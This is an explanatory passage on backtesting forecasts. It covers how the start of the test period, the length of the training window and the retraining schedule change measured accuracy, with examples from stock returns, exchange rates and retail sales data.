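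When the true difference is large, the smallest p-value almost never comes from a late split. A method that looks good only in short, recent test periods is therefore suspect. It may have started working recently, but a lucky result in a search would look the same.

### Stock returns and inflation by starting date

Hansen and Timmermann applied their test to 1,020 monthly returns on the S&P 500 share index, from 1926 to 2010. The benchmark forecast was the average past return. The competing model added the default spread, the difference in yield between BAA-rated and safer AAA-rated corporate bonds. They varied the start of the test period from July 1934 to May 2002 and always ended it in December 2010. They used a version of the test that allows for the changing variance of stock returns.

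The p-value was below 5–10% only when testing began between the early 1950s and the early 1970s. A researcher who started testing in 1960 could have reported that the default spread predicts returns, and one who started in 1980 that it does not. The smallest p-value, 0.034, would pass an ordinary 5% test. After a search over all the splits, however, it fails even a 10% test, which requires a p-value of 0.029 or lower.

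Replacing the default spread with the dividend yield gave stronger results. The dividend yield is the past year's dividends divided by the share price. The smallest p-value was below 0.001 and remained significant after the correction. The p-value was about 0.01 when testing began in the mid-1930s, and lower when it began in the late 1990s or later. The evidence from the long test period is more convincing than the later results would be on their own.

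For inflation, the benchmark predicted each month's change in US consumer prices from the changes in the previous two months. The larger model added four summary measures that Hansen and Timmermann had extracted from 131 economic series covering 1960 to 2007. When testing began in 1973, the larger model did far worse than the benchmark, with a T of −23 and a p-value near 1. The p-value dropped sharply for test periods beginning after the Federal Reserve changed its monetary policy in 1979. It fell below 0.10 for starts between 1980 and 1982 and fluctuated for later starts.

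A researcher who started the test in the 1980s might therefore have concluded that the extra data help. The paper gives the smallest p-value as 0.023 in one place and 0.018 in another, and neither is significant at the 5% level after the correction. When Hansen and Timmermann dropped all data before 1983, in case the policy change had distorted the result, the smallest p-value was 0.035, which is not significant even at the 10% level after the correction.

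### Twenty-one predictors of the equity premium

Kolev and Karapandza (2017), in *Out-of-sample equity premium predictability and sample split–invariant inference*, ran the same kind of search for 21 predictors of the equity premium, which is the return on the S&P 500 minus the interest rate on one-month Treasury bills. Fifteen were traditional, such as interest rates and ratios of prices to dividends or earnings, and six were measures of investor mood, such as the number of companies going public. The benchmark for each was the average of past premiums.

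Kolev and Karapandza tested every split between 5% and 95% of the data and plotted the p-value against the starting date of the test period. Next to it they plotted the out-of-sample R², which is one minus the ratio of the model's total squared error to the benchmark's. Readers can then see whether a conclusion holds for most starting dates or only a few. Every test period runs to the end of the data, so if the p-value rises for starts after 1973, the later years as a whole contain little evidence of predictability. That does not necessarily mean the predictor stopped working in 1973.

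They also summarised each plot in two numbers, the average and the maximum of the test statistic over all splits. To find out how large these would be by chance, they generated 9,999 artificial histories in which the predictor had no effect and repeated the whole search on each. These are the results for seven of the predictors:

| Predictor | Starting dates for which it beat the past average | p-value, average over splits | p-value, maximum over splits |
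|---|---|---|---|
| Dividend yield | before about 1973; late 1990s to about 2002 | 0.020 | 0.013 |
| Dividend-price ratio | before about 1973; late 1990s to about 2002 | 0.045 | 0.051 |
| Equity share in new issues | most dates outside the 1990s | 0.029 | 0.093 |
| Book-to-market ratio | before about 1950; briefly around 2000 | 0.123 | 0.061 |
| Treasury bill rate | before the early 1970s | 0.090 | 0.138 |
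| Default yield spread | mid-1950s to mid-1960s | 0.289 | 0.230 |
| Stock variance | none | 0.715 | 0.918 |

For most of these variables, a researcher could have supported either conclusion by choosing when the test period began. The two studies have the same results for the variables they share. The dividend yield passes the corrected tests and the default spread fails them.

When Kolev and Karapandza average over splits, four of the 21 predictors are significant at the 5% level, whereas about one would be by chance. Because searching over many predictors can also produce significant results by chance, they ran joint tests of all 21. The average over predictors and splits had a p-value of 0.0003, and the maximum over both had a p-value of 0.16. Several variables probably have weak predictive power, but the best of them isn't clearly better than the best of 21 useless variables could be by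 chance.

Kolev and Karapandza doubt that thresholds from general formulas, including Hansen and Timmermann's, work well for data like these. The dividend-price ratio changes very slowly, and a jump in share prices both raises the month's return and lowers the ratio. In artificial data with these properties, a 5% test using one published set of thresholds gave false findings 9.8% of the time when it used the average over splits and 13.3% when it used the maximum, even with 1,200 months of data. Simulating the null case with the data's own properties takes more computing but avoids this problem.

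### Diebold's objection

A more basic objection is that analysts who want to know whether a predictor matters shouldn't split the data at all. The economist Francis Diebold, who with Roberto Mariano devised the most widely used test for comparing forecasts, made this argument when he discussed a draft of Hansen and Timmermann, in *Equivalence Between Out-of-Sample Forecast Comparisons and Wald Statistics* (2015). The paper compares T with the Wald statistic, a standard measure of whether a coefficient differs from zero that uses all the data at once. In the simple case, the Wald statistic for n observations with mean m is W = n × m²/σ². Hansen and Timmermann proved that, in long series,

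T ≈ W(all the data) − W(initial training data) + log ρ

The approximation is already close in short series. In simulations with 200 observations, the correlation between its two sides was between 0.93 and 0.98.

The out-of-sample test starts from the full-sample evidence and subtracts the part already provided by the training data. For example, 100 observations with a variance of 1 and a mean of 0.22 give a full-sample Wald statistic of 4.84, above the usual 5% threshold of 3.84, so the mean is significantly different from zero. If the average is 0.28 in the first 50 observations, which are the training data, and 0.16 in the last 50, the training data have a Wald statistic of 3.92. The out-of-sample statistic T is then about 4.84 − 3.92 − 0.69 = 0.23, well below its threshold of 1.56. If the two halves swap places, T is about 2.87 and the test finds an improvement, although the full-sample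 result is unchanged.

Diebold (2013) concluded that comparing models out of sample reduces statistical power and "delivers no extra benefit", at least in the settings Hansen and Timmermann studied. Diebold (2015), in *Comparing Predictive Accuracy, Twenty Years Later*, added that the Diebold-Mariano test was meant for comparing forecasts, wherever they come from, and that simpler and more convincing full-sample methods exist for comparing models.

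The same waste affects analysts who use held-out data to choose predictors. Diebold later drew attention to work by Hirano and Wright, who found that this method often performs poorly in its conventional form but performs well when combined with bagging, which repeats the procedure on many resampled versions of the data and averages the results.

### What held-out data are still good for

In *Comment* (2015), part of a published discussion of Diebold's article, Hansen and Timmermann accept the loss of power but still think out-of-sample tests are worth running. Their main reason is that these tests protect against overfitting. Adding k useless predictors to a regression lowers its total squared error on the data used to fit it by k × σ² on average, but raises the total by the same amount when the analyst applies the fitted coefficients to new data.

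They measured how much searching it takes to overcome that handicap. In simulations with 50 observations, they built every four-predictor model from a pool of useless predictors. They then checked whether the best model beat the correct one by a margin that a single four-predictor model would reach in-sample 5% of the time. Out-of-sample, the chance of a false win reached 5% only when the pool contained 20 predictors, enough for 4,845 models. In-sample, the chance was above 70% with a pool of 25.

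This protection depends on leaving the handicap in place, but some tests adjust for it because a larger model that really is better can otherwise go undetected. Kolev and Karapandza used such an adjustment, which is one reason they needed a joint test of all 21 predictors. The protection covers searches over models but not searches over starting dates, which the *Comment* acknowledges can more than quadruple the 5% rate of false findings. The *Comment* recommends reporting in-sample and out-of-sample results together, because a model that forecasts well but fits poorly is more likely to have been lucky.

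The other defence is that full-sample tests and backtests measure different things. The equity premium in Kolev and Karapandza's data averaged 0.62% a month with a standard deviation of 5.59%. Over 1,020 months, that gives a Wald statistic of about 12.5, so the average premium is clearly above zero. But forecasting with the average of the past t months adds σ²/t to the squared error, where σ is the standard deviation, while forecasting zero adds the square of the true mean. If these estimates are exact, the past average becomes the better forecast only after (5.59/0.62)², or about 81 months of data. An investor with five years of data would do better on average by forecasting zero, even though the true premium is positive.

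Diebold's argument is therefore strongest for testing whether a variable has any effect, and weaker for forecasting with a limited history. Unlike a single full-sample statistic, a backtest also shows when a method worked and when it failed, as the plots by starting date do for the dividend-price ratio.

Starting the test early gives it the most statistical power, but it also scores the method on forecasts made with much less data than it will have in use. A test of the equity premium that began after two years would include many months in which the past average was a worse forecast than zero, although an investor today has decades of data. A reasonable compromise is to start testing at the shortest history the forecaster would accept for a real forecast, and to fix that date before looking at any results.

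## Exchange rates: how long the training window should be

A forecaster using a sliding window has to choose its length as well as where testing begins, whereas an expanding window requires only the second choice. The length determines how much of the past the model learns from. Economists who forecast exchange rates have used windows of ten to twenty-six years, and some of their conclusions depend on the length.

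### Losing to a forecast of no change

Meese and Rogoff (1983), in *Empirical Exchange Rate Models of the Seventies*, compared three economic models with a forecast that repeats today's exchange rate. Between them, the models used differences between countries in money supply, income, interest rates, expected inflation and trade balances. The study covered the dollar's exchange rate against the German mark, the Japanese yen, the British pound and a trade-weighted average of ten currencies.

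Meese and Rogoff's monthly data ran from March 1973, when the major currencies started to float, to June 1981. They fitted each model to the first 45 months, forecast one, three, six and twelve months ahead, then added the next month's data and fitted the model again. To give the models an advantage, they supplied the actual future values of the explanatory variables, which no real forecaster would have had.

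In the main comparison, none of the economic models had a lower RMSE than the no-change forecast at any horizon. The table shows the RMSEs at twelve months, roughly in per cent, for a variant with price levels in place of money supplies, which gave similar results:

| Dollar against | No change | Flexible-price model | Sticky-price model | Sticky-price model with trade balances |
|---|---|---|---|---|
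| Mark | 12.98 | 15.25 | 16.89 | 17.52 |
| Yen | 18.31 | 21.80 | 20.55 | 20.65 |
| Pound | 9.96 | 12.51 | 12.28 | 14.77 |
| Trade-weighted average | 8.65 | 10.48 | 9.52 | 9.45 |

Meese and Rogoff tried many other variants, and a few beat the no-change forecast, but none did so consistently. At twelve months, for example, the sticky-price model forecast the yen/mark rate with an RMSE of 16.0%, against 19.4% for the no-change forecast.

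The models could have failed because a few years of data were too little to estimate their coefficients, or because the relationships themselves were wrong or had changed. Meese and Rogoff tested this in *The Out-of-Sample Failure of Empirical Exchange Rate Models* (1983) by taking the coefficients from theory and earlier research and estimating only the intercept. The models still lost at horizons of up to twelve months, so estimation noise was probably not the main problem.

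Meese and Rogoff suggested that the oil shocks and changes in trade and economic policy might have altered the relationships. They tried once to allow for this, with a method that gave a 14-month-old observation about half the weight of the newest one. That method also failed, but it used only past values of the exchange rate.

### Ten years or twenty-six

Rossi and Inoue (2012), in *Out-of-Sample Forecast Tests Robust to the Choice of Window Size*, listed the training windows in seven well-known studies of exchange rates. The windows range from 42 to 216 observations, but some studies used monthly data and others quarterly. The shortest window by count, 42 quarters, covers more time than the 120 months used in two other studies. The longest window in time is 104 quarters, or 26 years.

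The list gives Meese and Rogoff's window as 93 months, but they describe starting with 45 months and adding one each round. This is an expanding window, although they called their method "rolling regressions".

Few of these choices have a stated reason. Brooks, Burke and Stanescu (2016) say in *Finite Sample Weighting of Recursive Forecast Errors* that researchers' choice between fixed, sliding and expanding schemes is more often than not "entirely arbitrary". A simple model shows what the choice should depend on.

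### What old data cost and what they save

Suppose a series varies around its mean with independent noise of variance v, and the mean is constant except for a jump of d that happened m periods ago. A forecaster predicts the next value as the average of the last R values.

If R is no larger than m, every value in the window comes from after the jump. The average differs from the true mean only by chance, with an expected squared error of v/R. The next value adds its own noise, so the forecast's expected squared error is v + v/R, which falls as R grows.

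If R is larger than m, the window also contains R − m values from before the jump. Each of these is off by d on average, so together they pull the forecast away from the current mean by d(R − m)/R. The expected squared error is then

v + v/R + (d(R − m)/R)²

No forecaster can avoid the first term. As the window grows, the second term, estimation noise, shrinks, and the third, the squared bias from old data, increases.

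To find the best length, write x for 1/R. The error becomes v + vx + d²(1 − mx)², and its slope with respect to x is v − 2md²(1 − mx). The slope is zero when

1 − mx = v/(2md²)

The left-hand side equals (R − m)/R, which is the share of the window that comes from before the jump. The best window therefore contains a share v/(2md²) of old data, and its length is

R = m / (1 − v/(2md²))

This works when 2md² is greater than v. Otherwise the error keeps falling as the window grows, and the forecaster should use all the data. The forecaster should also use all the data if the formula gives a window longer than the series.

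With v = 1 and m = 20, a jump of 1 gives a best length of 20 / (1 − 1/40), or about 20.5. A jump of 0.5 gives about 22, and a jump of 0.2 gives about 53. If the jump is smaller than about 0.16, the forecaster should ignore it. The expected squared errors are:

| Window length R | No jump | Jump of 0.2 | Jump of 0.5 | Jump of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.100 | 1.100 | 1.100 | 1.100 |
| 20 | 1.050 | 1.050 | 1.050 | 1.050 |
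| 40 | 1.025 | 1.035 | 1.088 | 1.275 |
| 53 | 1.019 | 1.034 | 1.116 | 1.407 |
| 100 | 1.010 | 1.036 | 1.170 | 1.650 |
| 200 | 1.005 | 1.037 | 1.208 | 1.815 |

For a jump of 0.2, any window from 40 to 200 periods gives almost the same accuracy, so a forecaster who expects only small changes gains little by searching for the best length. For a jump of 1, a window that is too long raises the error much more than one that is too short. A window of 10 periods, half the best length, raises it by about 5%, while a window of 200 raises it by about 73%.

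### When a sliding window beats an expanding one

The jump gets older as time passes, so the best length changes from round to round. Suppose the noise variance is 1 and the mean jumps by 0.5 after 100 months. The table compares a sliding window of 60 months with an expanding window that starts in month 1:

| Months since the jump | Sliding window | Expanding window |
|---|---|---|
| Before the jump (month 100) | 1.017 | 1.010 |
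| 1 | 1.258 | 1.255 |
| 20 | 1.128 | 1.182 |
| 60 | 1.017 | 1.104 |
| 120 | 1.017 | 1.056 |
| 400 | 1.017 | 1.012 |

Right after the jump, both windows contain almost entirely old data and are equally bad. The sliding window drops its last old observation after 60 months. The expanding window keeps all 100 old months, but they make up a shrinking share of it. After about 320 months, the expanding window is more accurate again.

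A sliding window is therefore better when changes in the series are large relative to its noise and frequent enough that the old data never become a small share of the total. An expanding window is better when the series is stable, the changes are small, or there are too few data to discard any. If the mean jumps several times in the same direction, the oldest data are the most misleading, but if it returns to an earlier level, data from before the first jump become useful again.

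The best share of old data also depends on the number of coefficients. Pesaran and Timmermann (2006), in *Selection of Estimation Window in the Presence of Breaks*, studied the same trade-off for regressions. If the noise variance stays constant, the best share for a model with p coefficients is roughly p times the best share for a simple average, because there is more estimation noise to reduce. In the example with m = 20 and a jump of 0.5, the best share for a simple average is 10%, which gives a window of 22 periods. A model with six coefficients whose forecast shifts by the same amount would need about 60%, or a window of about 50 periods.

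Changes in the noise also affect the answer. If the older data in that example had half the noise variance, the best share for the simple average would rise from 10% to about 14%. If the older data had twice the variance, it would be zero. When the noise increases but the mean stays the same, the forecaster should use all the data, because the older observations are more precise.

Estimation noise is greatest in the early rounds of an expanding backtest. Brooks and colleagues propose starting the test as early as possible anyway and weighting each squared error in inverse proportion to the forecast variance that the model implies. For a forecast based on the average of t observations, the weight is proportional to t/(t + 1), which is 0.83 for five observations and 0.99 for a hundred. The adjustment is small for a simple average and larger for a model with many coefficients. In their small-sample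 simulations, this weighting picked the correct model considerably more often than the usual method.

### Choosing a length when nobody knows the date of the jump

A forecaster rarely knows when the last change happened or how large it was. Pesaran and Timmermann compared five ways to proceed:

- **Post-break window.** Estimate the date of the last change with a statistical test and train only on later data.
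- **Trade-off.** Estimate the date and size of the change, then use the formula for the best share of old data.
- **Cross-validation.** Set aside the most recent quarter of the data, try every possible starting date for the training window, and keep the one with the smallest average squared error on the data set aside.
- **Weighted average.** Make a forecast from each starting date and average them, with more weight on those that had smaller errors on the recent data.
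- **Simple average.** Average the forecasts from all starting dates equally.

The last three methods don't need an estimate of when the change happened, although a forecaster can use one to limit the starting dates. Cross-validation is a small backtest inside the training data. A backtest of a method that chooses its own window must therefore repeat the choice in every round, using only data from before that round's forecast origin.

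Pesaran and Timmermann simulated 5,000 series for each of several kinds of change. In each series, one variable helped to predict another. The table gives the mean squared error of each method as a fraction of the error from training on all the data. The series have 100 observations, with the change in the middle, and the last three methods do not use an estimated date:

| What changed | Post-break | Trade-off | Cross-validation | Weighted average | Simple average |
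|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.017 | 1.017 | 1.032 | 1.014 | 1.030 |
| Predictor's effect rose from 1 to 1.5 | 0.862 | 0.868 | 0.833 | 0.844 | 0.825 |
| Predictor's effect rose from 1 to 2 | 0.487 | 0.498 | 0.493 | 0.670 | 0.546 |
| Noise became four times as large | 1.104 | 1.096 | 1.033 | 1.023 | 1.039 |

These methods lose at most about 3% in accuracy when nothing changes, and they reduce the error by between 13% and 51% when the predictor's effect changes. For most forecasters the possible loss is worth accepting, unless they have good reason to think that only the noise can change.

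The simple average did best for the smaller change because the test often failed to detect it. When the smaller change came after observation 25, the estimated dates averaged 16, so the windows were too long. The larger change was easier to date, and training only on data after the change then worked best.

The trade-off method was usually slightly worse than the post-break window, although it uses the formula for the best window length. The formula needs the date and size of the change, and errors in estimating them cancelled the small gain from adding a few old observations. The formula is more useful for understanding the problem than for setting the length directly.

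Averaging also has theoretical support. Pesaran and Pick (2011), in *Forecast combination across estimation windows*, showed that for random walks and simple regressions, averaging forecasts over several windows gives lower bias and RMSE than using a single window for all but the smallest changes in the model's parameters.

### Testing every window length at once

Trying several window lengths can improve forecasts and also help a researcher test whether a model has any predictive ability. A single length may be wrong for the series, causing the test to miss a real effect. But trying many lengths and reporting only the best increases the rate of false findings, for the same reason that searching over starting dates does.

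Rossi and Inoue measured the second risk with simulated series of 200 observations in which neither method was better. They used three kinds of test at the 5% level. A researcher who tried every window length from 30 to 170 observations and reported the most favourable result would have had a false-finding rate between 17.5% and 25.3%. With only five lengths, the rate was still between 12.9% and 14.5%.

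They compute the test statistic for every window length from 15% to 85% of the sample and use either the maximum or the average. Kolev and Karapandza later applied the same two summaries to starting dates. For a two-sided comparison of two unrelated models at the 5% level, the threshold is 2.75 for the maximum and 1.74 for the average, instead of the usual 1.96.

The maximum test can detect an effect that most single windows would miss. In one simulation, a predictor worked only for the first 80 of 200 periods. A test with a 40-period window detected this effect 90% of the time, and a test with an 80-period window detected it 23% of the time. The maximum test detected it 94% of the time and the average test 65%.

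### Exchange rates again

Rossi and Inoue then applied these tests to monthly exchange rates between the dollar and ten other currencies from March 1973 to January 2008. They compared two models with the no-change forecast. The interest-parity model predicts the change in the exchange rate from the difference between the two countries' short-term interest rates. The Taylor-rule model, named after a formula for how central banks set interest rates, uses differences in inflation and in the output gap (the distance between actual output and its trend).

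The test statistic comes from Clark and McCracken. When the benchmark predicts no change, the statistic is the sum of (actual change × predicted change) over the test months, divided by the model's mean squared error. It is large when the model tends to get the direction right, especially for big movements. A significant result means that the model contains useful information about future changes, but its errors can still be larger than those of the no-change forecast. For example, if a currency rises by 1% and the model predicted 3%, the product is positive, but the model missed by 2 percentage points and the no-change forecast by only 1.

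With a window of 120 months, the interest-parity model passed for Canada and Italy and the Taylor-rule model for Canada and the United Kingdom. These are the results for six of the countries, with asterisks marking significance at the 5% level:

| Country | Interest parity: 120 months | Interest parity: maximum | Interest parity: average | Taylor rule: 120 months | Taylor rule: maximum | Taylor rule: average |
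|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canada | 15.62* | 73.06* | 7.13* | 30.07* | 44.44* | 15.75* |
| Italy | 12.31* | 24.99* | −2.07 | −6.88 | 27.40* | −5.33 |
| United Kingdom | −20.58 | 9.06* | −11.65 | 6.88* | 22.26* | −1.68 |
| Sweden | −22.28 | 57.79* | −2.38 | −12.70 | 42.26* | 5.58* |
| Japan | −5.88 | 10.43* | −3.20 | 2.55 | 7.30* | −4.59 |
| Germany | −17.28 | 3.83 | −11.91 | −21.30 | 0.87 | −15.54 |

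Across all the countries, the maximum test was significant for six of eight interest-parity models and seven of nine Taylor-rule models. About one of these seventeen tests would be significant by chance, although the tests are not independent because every rate involves the dollar. Rossi and Inoue conclude that the evidence for predictability is stronger than single-window results suggest, but they warn that searching across countries and models can produce false findings, which their tests do not correct for.

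The average test was significant in only four of the seventeen cases. The maximum test shows whether a model has predictive ability at some window length, while the average test shows whether it has predictive ability over the range as a whole. Forecasters must choose a length before seeing the results, so the average test is closer to what they can expect. By the average test, only Canada has solid evidence for both models.

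### Why short windows did better

The models tended to show predictive ability at the shorter window lengths. Rossi and Inoue think this is because the relationship between exchange rates and economic conditions changes over time. A short window drops outdated data sooner, as in the example of the jump, and this benefit can outweigh the extra estimation noise.

Shorter windows also leave more months for testing. In the simulation where the predictor stopped working after 80 periods, the 80-period window failed largely because testing began after the effect had ended, while the 40-period window had 40 test periods in which the predictor still worked. A short window can therefore look better because of the months it is tested on as well as the data it is trained on.

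Scoring every length on the same test windows removes this difference. With 60 months of data and candidate lengths of 12, 24 and 36 months, all three backtests should start testing in month 37, even though the shorter lengths would allow an earlier start.

Later work supports the view that the relationship is unstable. Rossi (2013), in *Exchange Rate Predictability*, reviewed the literature and ran new tests on up-to-date data. No predictor worked for all countries and periods, and those that worked usually did so only for some countries and short periods. Taylor-rule models were the most consistent at short horizons, and the forecast of no change remained the hardest benchmark to beat.

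Engel and Wu (2025), in *Exchange Rate Models are Better than You Think*, found that a standard model fits the dollar very well in the twenty-first century. The same model fitted poorly from the 1970s to the 1990s, and its fit has improved almost steadily since. This result is about fit, not forecasts. But if the relationship has become stronger, an expanding window that starts in 1973 mixes recent data with decades when it was weak, while a ten-year sliding window would by now contain only the stronger period.

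## Retail sales: how often to retrain between rounds

A forecaster doesn't have to refit the model each time the forecast origin moves. Refitting takes computing time, and a retailer with millions of series needs a lot of it. A backtest needs a retraining schedule as well as a window length, and the schedule affects both the computing time and the measured errors.

### Refitting, updating and freezing

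Suppose a model forecasts next week's sales as 20 + 0.8 × this week's sales, in thousands. Sales this week are 100, so the forecast is 100 for next week and for every week after that. Next week's sales then turn out to be 150. The forecaster has three options:

- Refit the model on data that include the new value. The equation might become 16 + 0.86 × sales, which gives a forecast of 145.
- Update the model by feeding the new value into the old equation, which gives 140.
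- Freeze the forecast and keep the 100 from a week ago.

Refitting can mean re-estimating a model's coefficients or choosing its form again, for example whether it has a trend or a seasonal pattern. Katz (2026), in *When Should Forecasting Models Be Re-Specified?*, re-estimated the coefficients in every round but varied how often the form could change. The data were 47,982 monthly series from the M4 competition, the M5's predecessor, with 36 rounds each. Choosing the form every eighth round instead of every round raised the average error by 0.06% and took a sixth of the computing time. Choosing it only once raised the error by 0.87%. Spiliotis and Petropoulos (2024), in *On the update frequency of univariate forecasting models*, had already found that partial updating can match full updating on monthly and daily series.

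### What refitting costs

If a backtest has K origins and the forecaster refits at every r-th origin, the computing time is

time = ceil(K/r) × F + K × P

where F is the time for one fit, P is the time to produce the forecasts at one origin, and "ceil" means rounding up. With 52 weekly origins and a fit that takes ten minutes, the totals are:

| Refit every | Number of fits | Total minutes if P = 1 | Total minutes if P = 10 |
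|---|---|---|---|
| week | 52 | 572 | 1,040 |
| 4 weeks | 13 | 182 | 650 |
| 52 weeks | 1 | 62 | 530 |

Refitting every four weeks saves 68% of the time when forecasting is quick, but only 38% when forecasting takes as long as fitting.

### Ten schedules over a year of sales

*On the retraining frequency of global forecasting models* (Zanotti, 2025) tested how much accuracy global models lose when they are retrained less often. A global model is fitted to many series at once, whereas a local model is fitted to one. The study used 28,298 of the M5's daily product-store series and 15,053 weekly series from VN1, a 2024 competition with sales from 46 mostly online retailers. Of the ten global models, five were neural networks, four were based on decision trees and one was a linear regression. Two of the ten were too slow for the daily data.

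The training window expanded, and the origin moved one step at a time through a final test year. Forecasts reached 28 days ahead for the daily series and 13 weeks ahead for the weekly ones, so the test year allowed 337 daily or 40 weekly origins. Zanotti refitted the models at intervals of 7 to 364 days for the daily series and 1 to 52 weeks for the weekly ones. Each model kept its coefficients between fits.

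The table shows two of the models on the daily data. XGBoost forecasts with decision trees, and the multi-layer perceptron (MLP) is a simple neural network. The RMSSE is the M5's scaled error, here without dollar weights. The quantile loss scores forecasts of the range of possible sales, such as the level that sales should stay below 95% of the time. Retailers use these forecasts to set safety stocks.

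| Refit every | Fits | XGBoost: RMSSE | XGBoost: quantile loss | XGBoost: seconds | MLP: RMSSE | MLP: quantile loss | MLP: seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 days | 49 | 0.738 | 0.245 | 15,417 | 0.804 | 0.263 | 17,583 |
| 30 days | 12 | 0.738 | 0.247 | 4,413 | 0.802 | 0.266 | 12,219 |
| 90 days | 4 | 0.738 | 0.251 | 2,022 | 0.803 | 0.272 | 11,156 |
| 364 days | 1 | 0.736 | 0.254 | 1,160 | 0.802 | 0.277 | 10,639 |

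The RMSSE hardly changed even when the model was almost a year old. The quantile loss rose steadily, by about 4% for XGBoost and 5% for the MLP. One likely reason is that the study set the width of the ranges from errors in a validation period before each fit, so the widths were as out of date as the model.

The computing times closely follow the formula above. They imply that XGBoost needed about 297 seconds per fit and less than 3 seconds per day of forecasts, while the MLP needed about 145 and 31 seconds, respectively. Fitting once instead of weekly therefore saved 92% of the computing time for XGBoost but only 39% for the MLP. For a retailer with 200,000 products in 5,000 stores, paying $3.50 an hour for computing, Zanotti estimated the average cost across models at about $755,000 with weekly refits, $380,000 with monthly refits and $270,000 with a single fit.

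On the weekly data, several models did better with fewer refits. The RMSSE of NHITS, one of the larger neural networks, fell from 1.705 with weekly refits to 1.451 with a single fit. Some of this improvement is probably chance, because it would be odd if newer data made forecasts worse. Refitting NHITS every 10 weeks gave 1.528 and every 13 weeks gave 1.453, although both schedules have four fits and differ only in timing. For some models, quantile losses rose more on the weekly data than on the daily data, including a 12% rise for two of the neural networks after a year without refitting.

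The expanding window also helps explain why refitting mattered so little. Each daily series had at least two years of training data, so a week's new sales made up less than 1% of the data in the next fit.

### How much successive forecasts change

A shop that orders stock for 30 June may forecast that day's sales on 10 June and again on 11 June. If the forecast moves from 90 to 110 and back again, the shop has to keep changing its orders. Forecast stability is the consistency of forecasts for the same date from successive origins. *Analyzing the retraining frequency of global forecasting models*, Zanotti's follow-up study, measured it with the average over target dates of

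|new forecast − old forecast| / ((|new forecast| + |old forecast|) / 2)

which is 20/100 = 0.2 for a move from 90 to 110. Lower values mean smaller revisions. These are the results for five models:

| Model | Daily data: weekly refits | Daily data: one fit | Weekly data: weekly refits | Weekly data: one fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear regression | 0.188 | 0.196 | 0.086 | 0.083 |
| XGBoost | 0.075 | 0.073 | 0.146 | 0.113 |
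| CatBoost (decision trees) | 0.120 | 0.023 | 0.312 | 0.095 |
| MLP | 0.499 | 0.552 | 0.457 | 0.451 |
| TCN (neural network) | 0.497 | 0.003 | 0.599 | 0.013 |

Forecasts change because new data arrive and because refitting changes the model. If the model is fitted only once, only new data can change its forecasts. Most of the changes in CatBoost's forecasts therefore came from refitting, while most of the changes in XGBoost's forecasts on the daily data came from new sales.

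Small revisions are not always a good sign, since a forecast that never changes has no revisions at all. On the weekly data, the TCN had an RMSSE of 1.960 under all ten retraining schedules, and its forecasts barely moved once refitting stopped. It had probably learned to respond very little to recent sales, which would explain why retraining less often did not make it less accurate.

The follow-up also included local models and 2,557 daily series from the M4. On these series, exponential smoothing, which forecasts from a weighted average of past values, had an RMSSE of 1.606 with weekly refits and 5.449 with a single fit. The RMSSE of the linear regression, a global model, rose only from 1.578 to 1.584. The study attributes this difference to what global models learn from many series at once. But with a single fit, the forecast revisions for exponential smoothing were 0.000, which suggests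 that its forecasts were not updated with new data, whereas the regression received new data every day.

Freezing the models between fits could alone explain most of the increase in error. In a random walk, the typical error grows with the square root of the time between the last data used and the target date. That time averages 17.5 days with weekly refits and 182.5 days with a single fit, so the error should rise by a factor of about √(182.5/17.5), or 3.2. The actual factor was 3.4. A fair test of whether local models lose accuracy faster would need to update them with new data between fits.

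### Averaging several models

Averaging forecasts from several models multiplies the computation needed for refitting, because each model must be refitted. *The cost of ensembling*, the companion study, tested eight such averages, or ensembles, on the same retail data with the same backtest. Four combined the two to five most accurate models, and four combined the two to five fastest.

On the daily data, the two most accurate models were XGBoost and LightGBM. Averaging their forecasts gave a slightly worse RMSSE than XGBoost alone (0.741 against 0.739) and a slightly better quantile loss (0.244 against 0.246), but took almost four times as long to compute. On the weekly data, the best pair had an RMSSE of 1.478, compared with 1.554 for the best single model. Adding a fourth model to an ensemble of three did not improve accuracy and made it eight times as slow, because the fourth was a random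 forest, a slow method that averages many decision trees.

These figures probably overstate the performance of the accuracy-based ensembles, because the study chose their member models by error over the same test year. A retailer would have had to choose them from earlier results. Even with this advantage, none of the eight ensembles had a lower RMSSE than XGBoost on the daily data.

Refitting less often did little harm to point forecasts here too. With a single fit, the RMSSE of the speed-based ensembles rose by less than 2% on the daily data and less than 3% on the weekly data. The average cost of an ensemble for the large retailer fell from about $2.25 million with weekly refits to about $500,000 with a single fit.

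### Testing the schedule that people will use

Armstrong's principle of testing a method in the situation where people will use it also applies to retraining. If a company will refit its model every month and update it daily, the backtest should follow the same schedule.

A backtest that refits at every origin underestimates the error of a model that the company will refit once a year, because the model in the backtest is always trained on the latest data. In the retail data the underestimate is small, about 5% of the quantile loss for the MLP. For the exponential smoothing forecasts on the M4 series, a backtest with weekly refits would show less than a third of the error that a user would get by making one forecast a year and leaving it unchanged.

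A backtest that never refits has the opposite fault if the company refits monthly, because its errors include the effect of ageing that won't happen in use. The errors are also hard to interpret because the model gets older as the test moves forward. A higher error in December may come from the model's age or from December sales being harder to forecast.

Forecasters with limited computing time can refit less often without reducing the number of origins. Thirteen fits are enough for 13 origins four weeks apart, or for 52 weekly origins with a refit every fourth week. The second design takes little more computing time when forecasting is quick, and it measures the model's errors from zero to three weeks after a fit instead of only immediately after one.

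### Separating an old model from a hard period

The natural check is to plot the error against the time since the last fit, but the raw errors can mislead. In the following invented example, the third quarter is hard for any model, and each quarter of age adds 1 to the error:

| Quarter | Refitted every quarter | Refitted every half-year | Never refitted | Never refitted minus refitted every quarter |
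|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| 2 | 10 | 11 | 11 | 1 |
| 3 | 14 | 14 | 16 | 2 |
| 4 | 10 | 11 | 13 | 3 |

The errors of the model that was never refitted peak in the third quarter and then fall, which makes it look as if the model improved. The half-yearly schedule is even more misleading. Its fresh models have an average error of 12 and its quarter-old models 11, because one of the fresh models was tested on the hard third quarter.

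The last column controls for how hard each quarter is to forecast by comparing two copies of the model on the same test window, as in the paired comparisons of the M5 models. It rises linearly with age. A flat line would mean that refitting gains nothing, and a sudden jump would suggest a change in the series. If errors grow in proportion to the difficulty of the period, the ratio of the two errors is a better measure than the difference. With an expanding window, the gap also includes the benefit of the extra training data, which a company also loses by not refitting.

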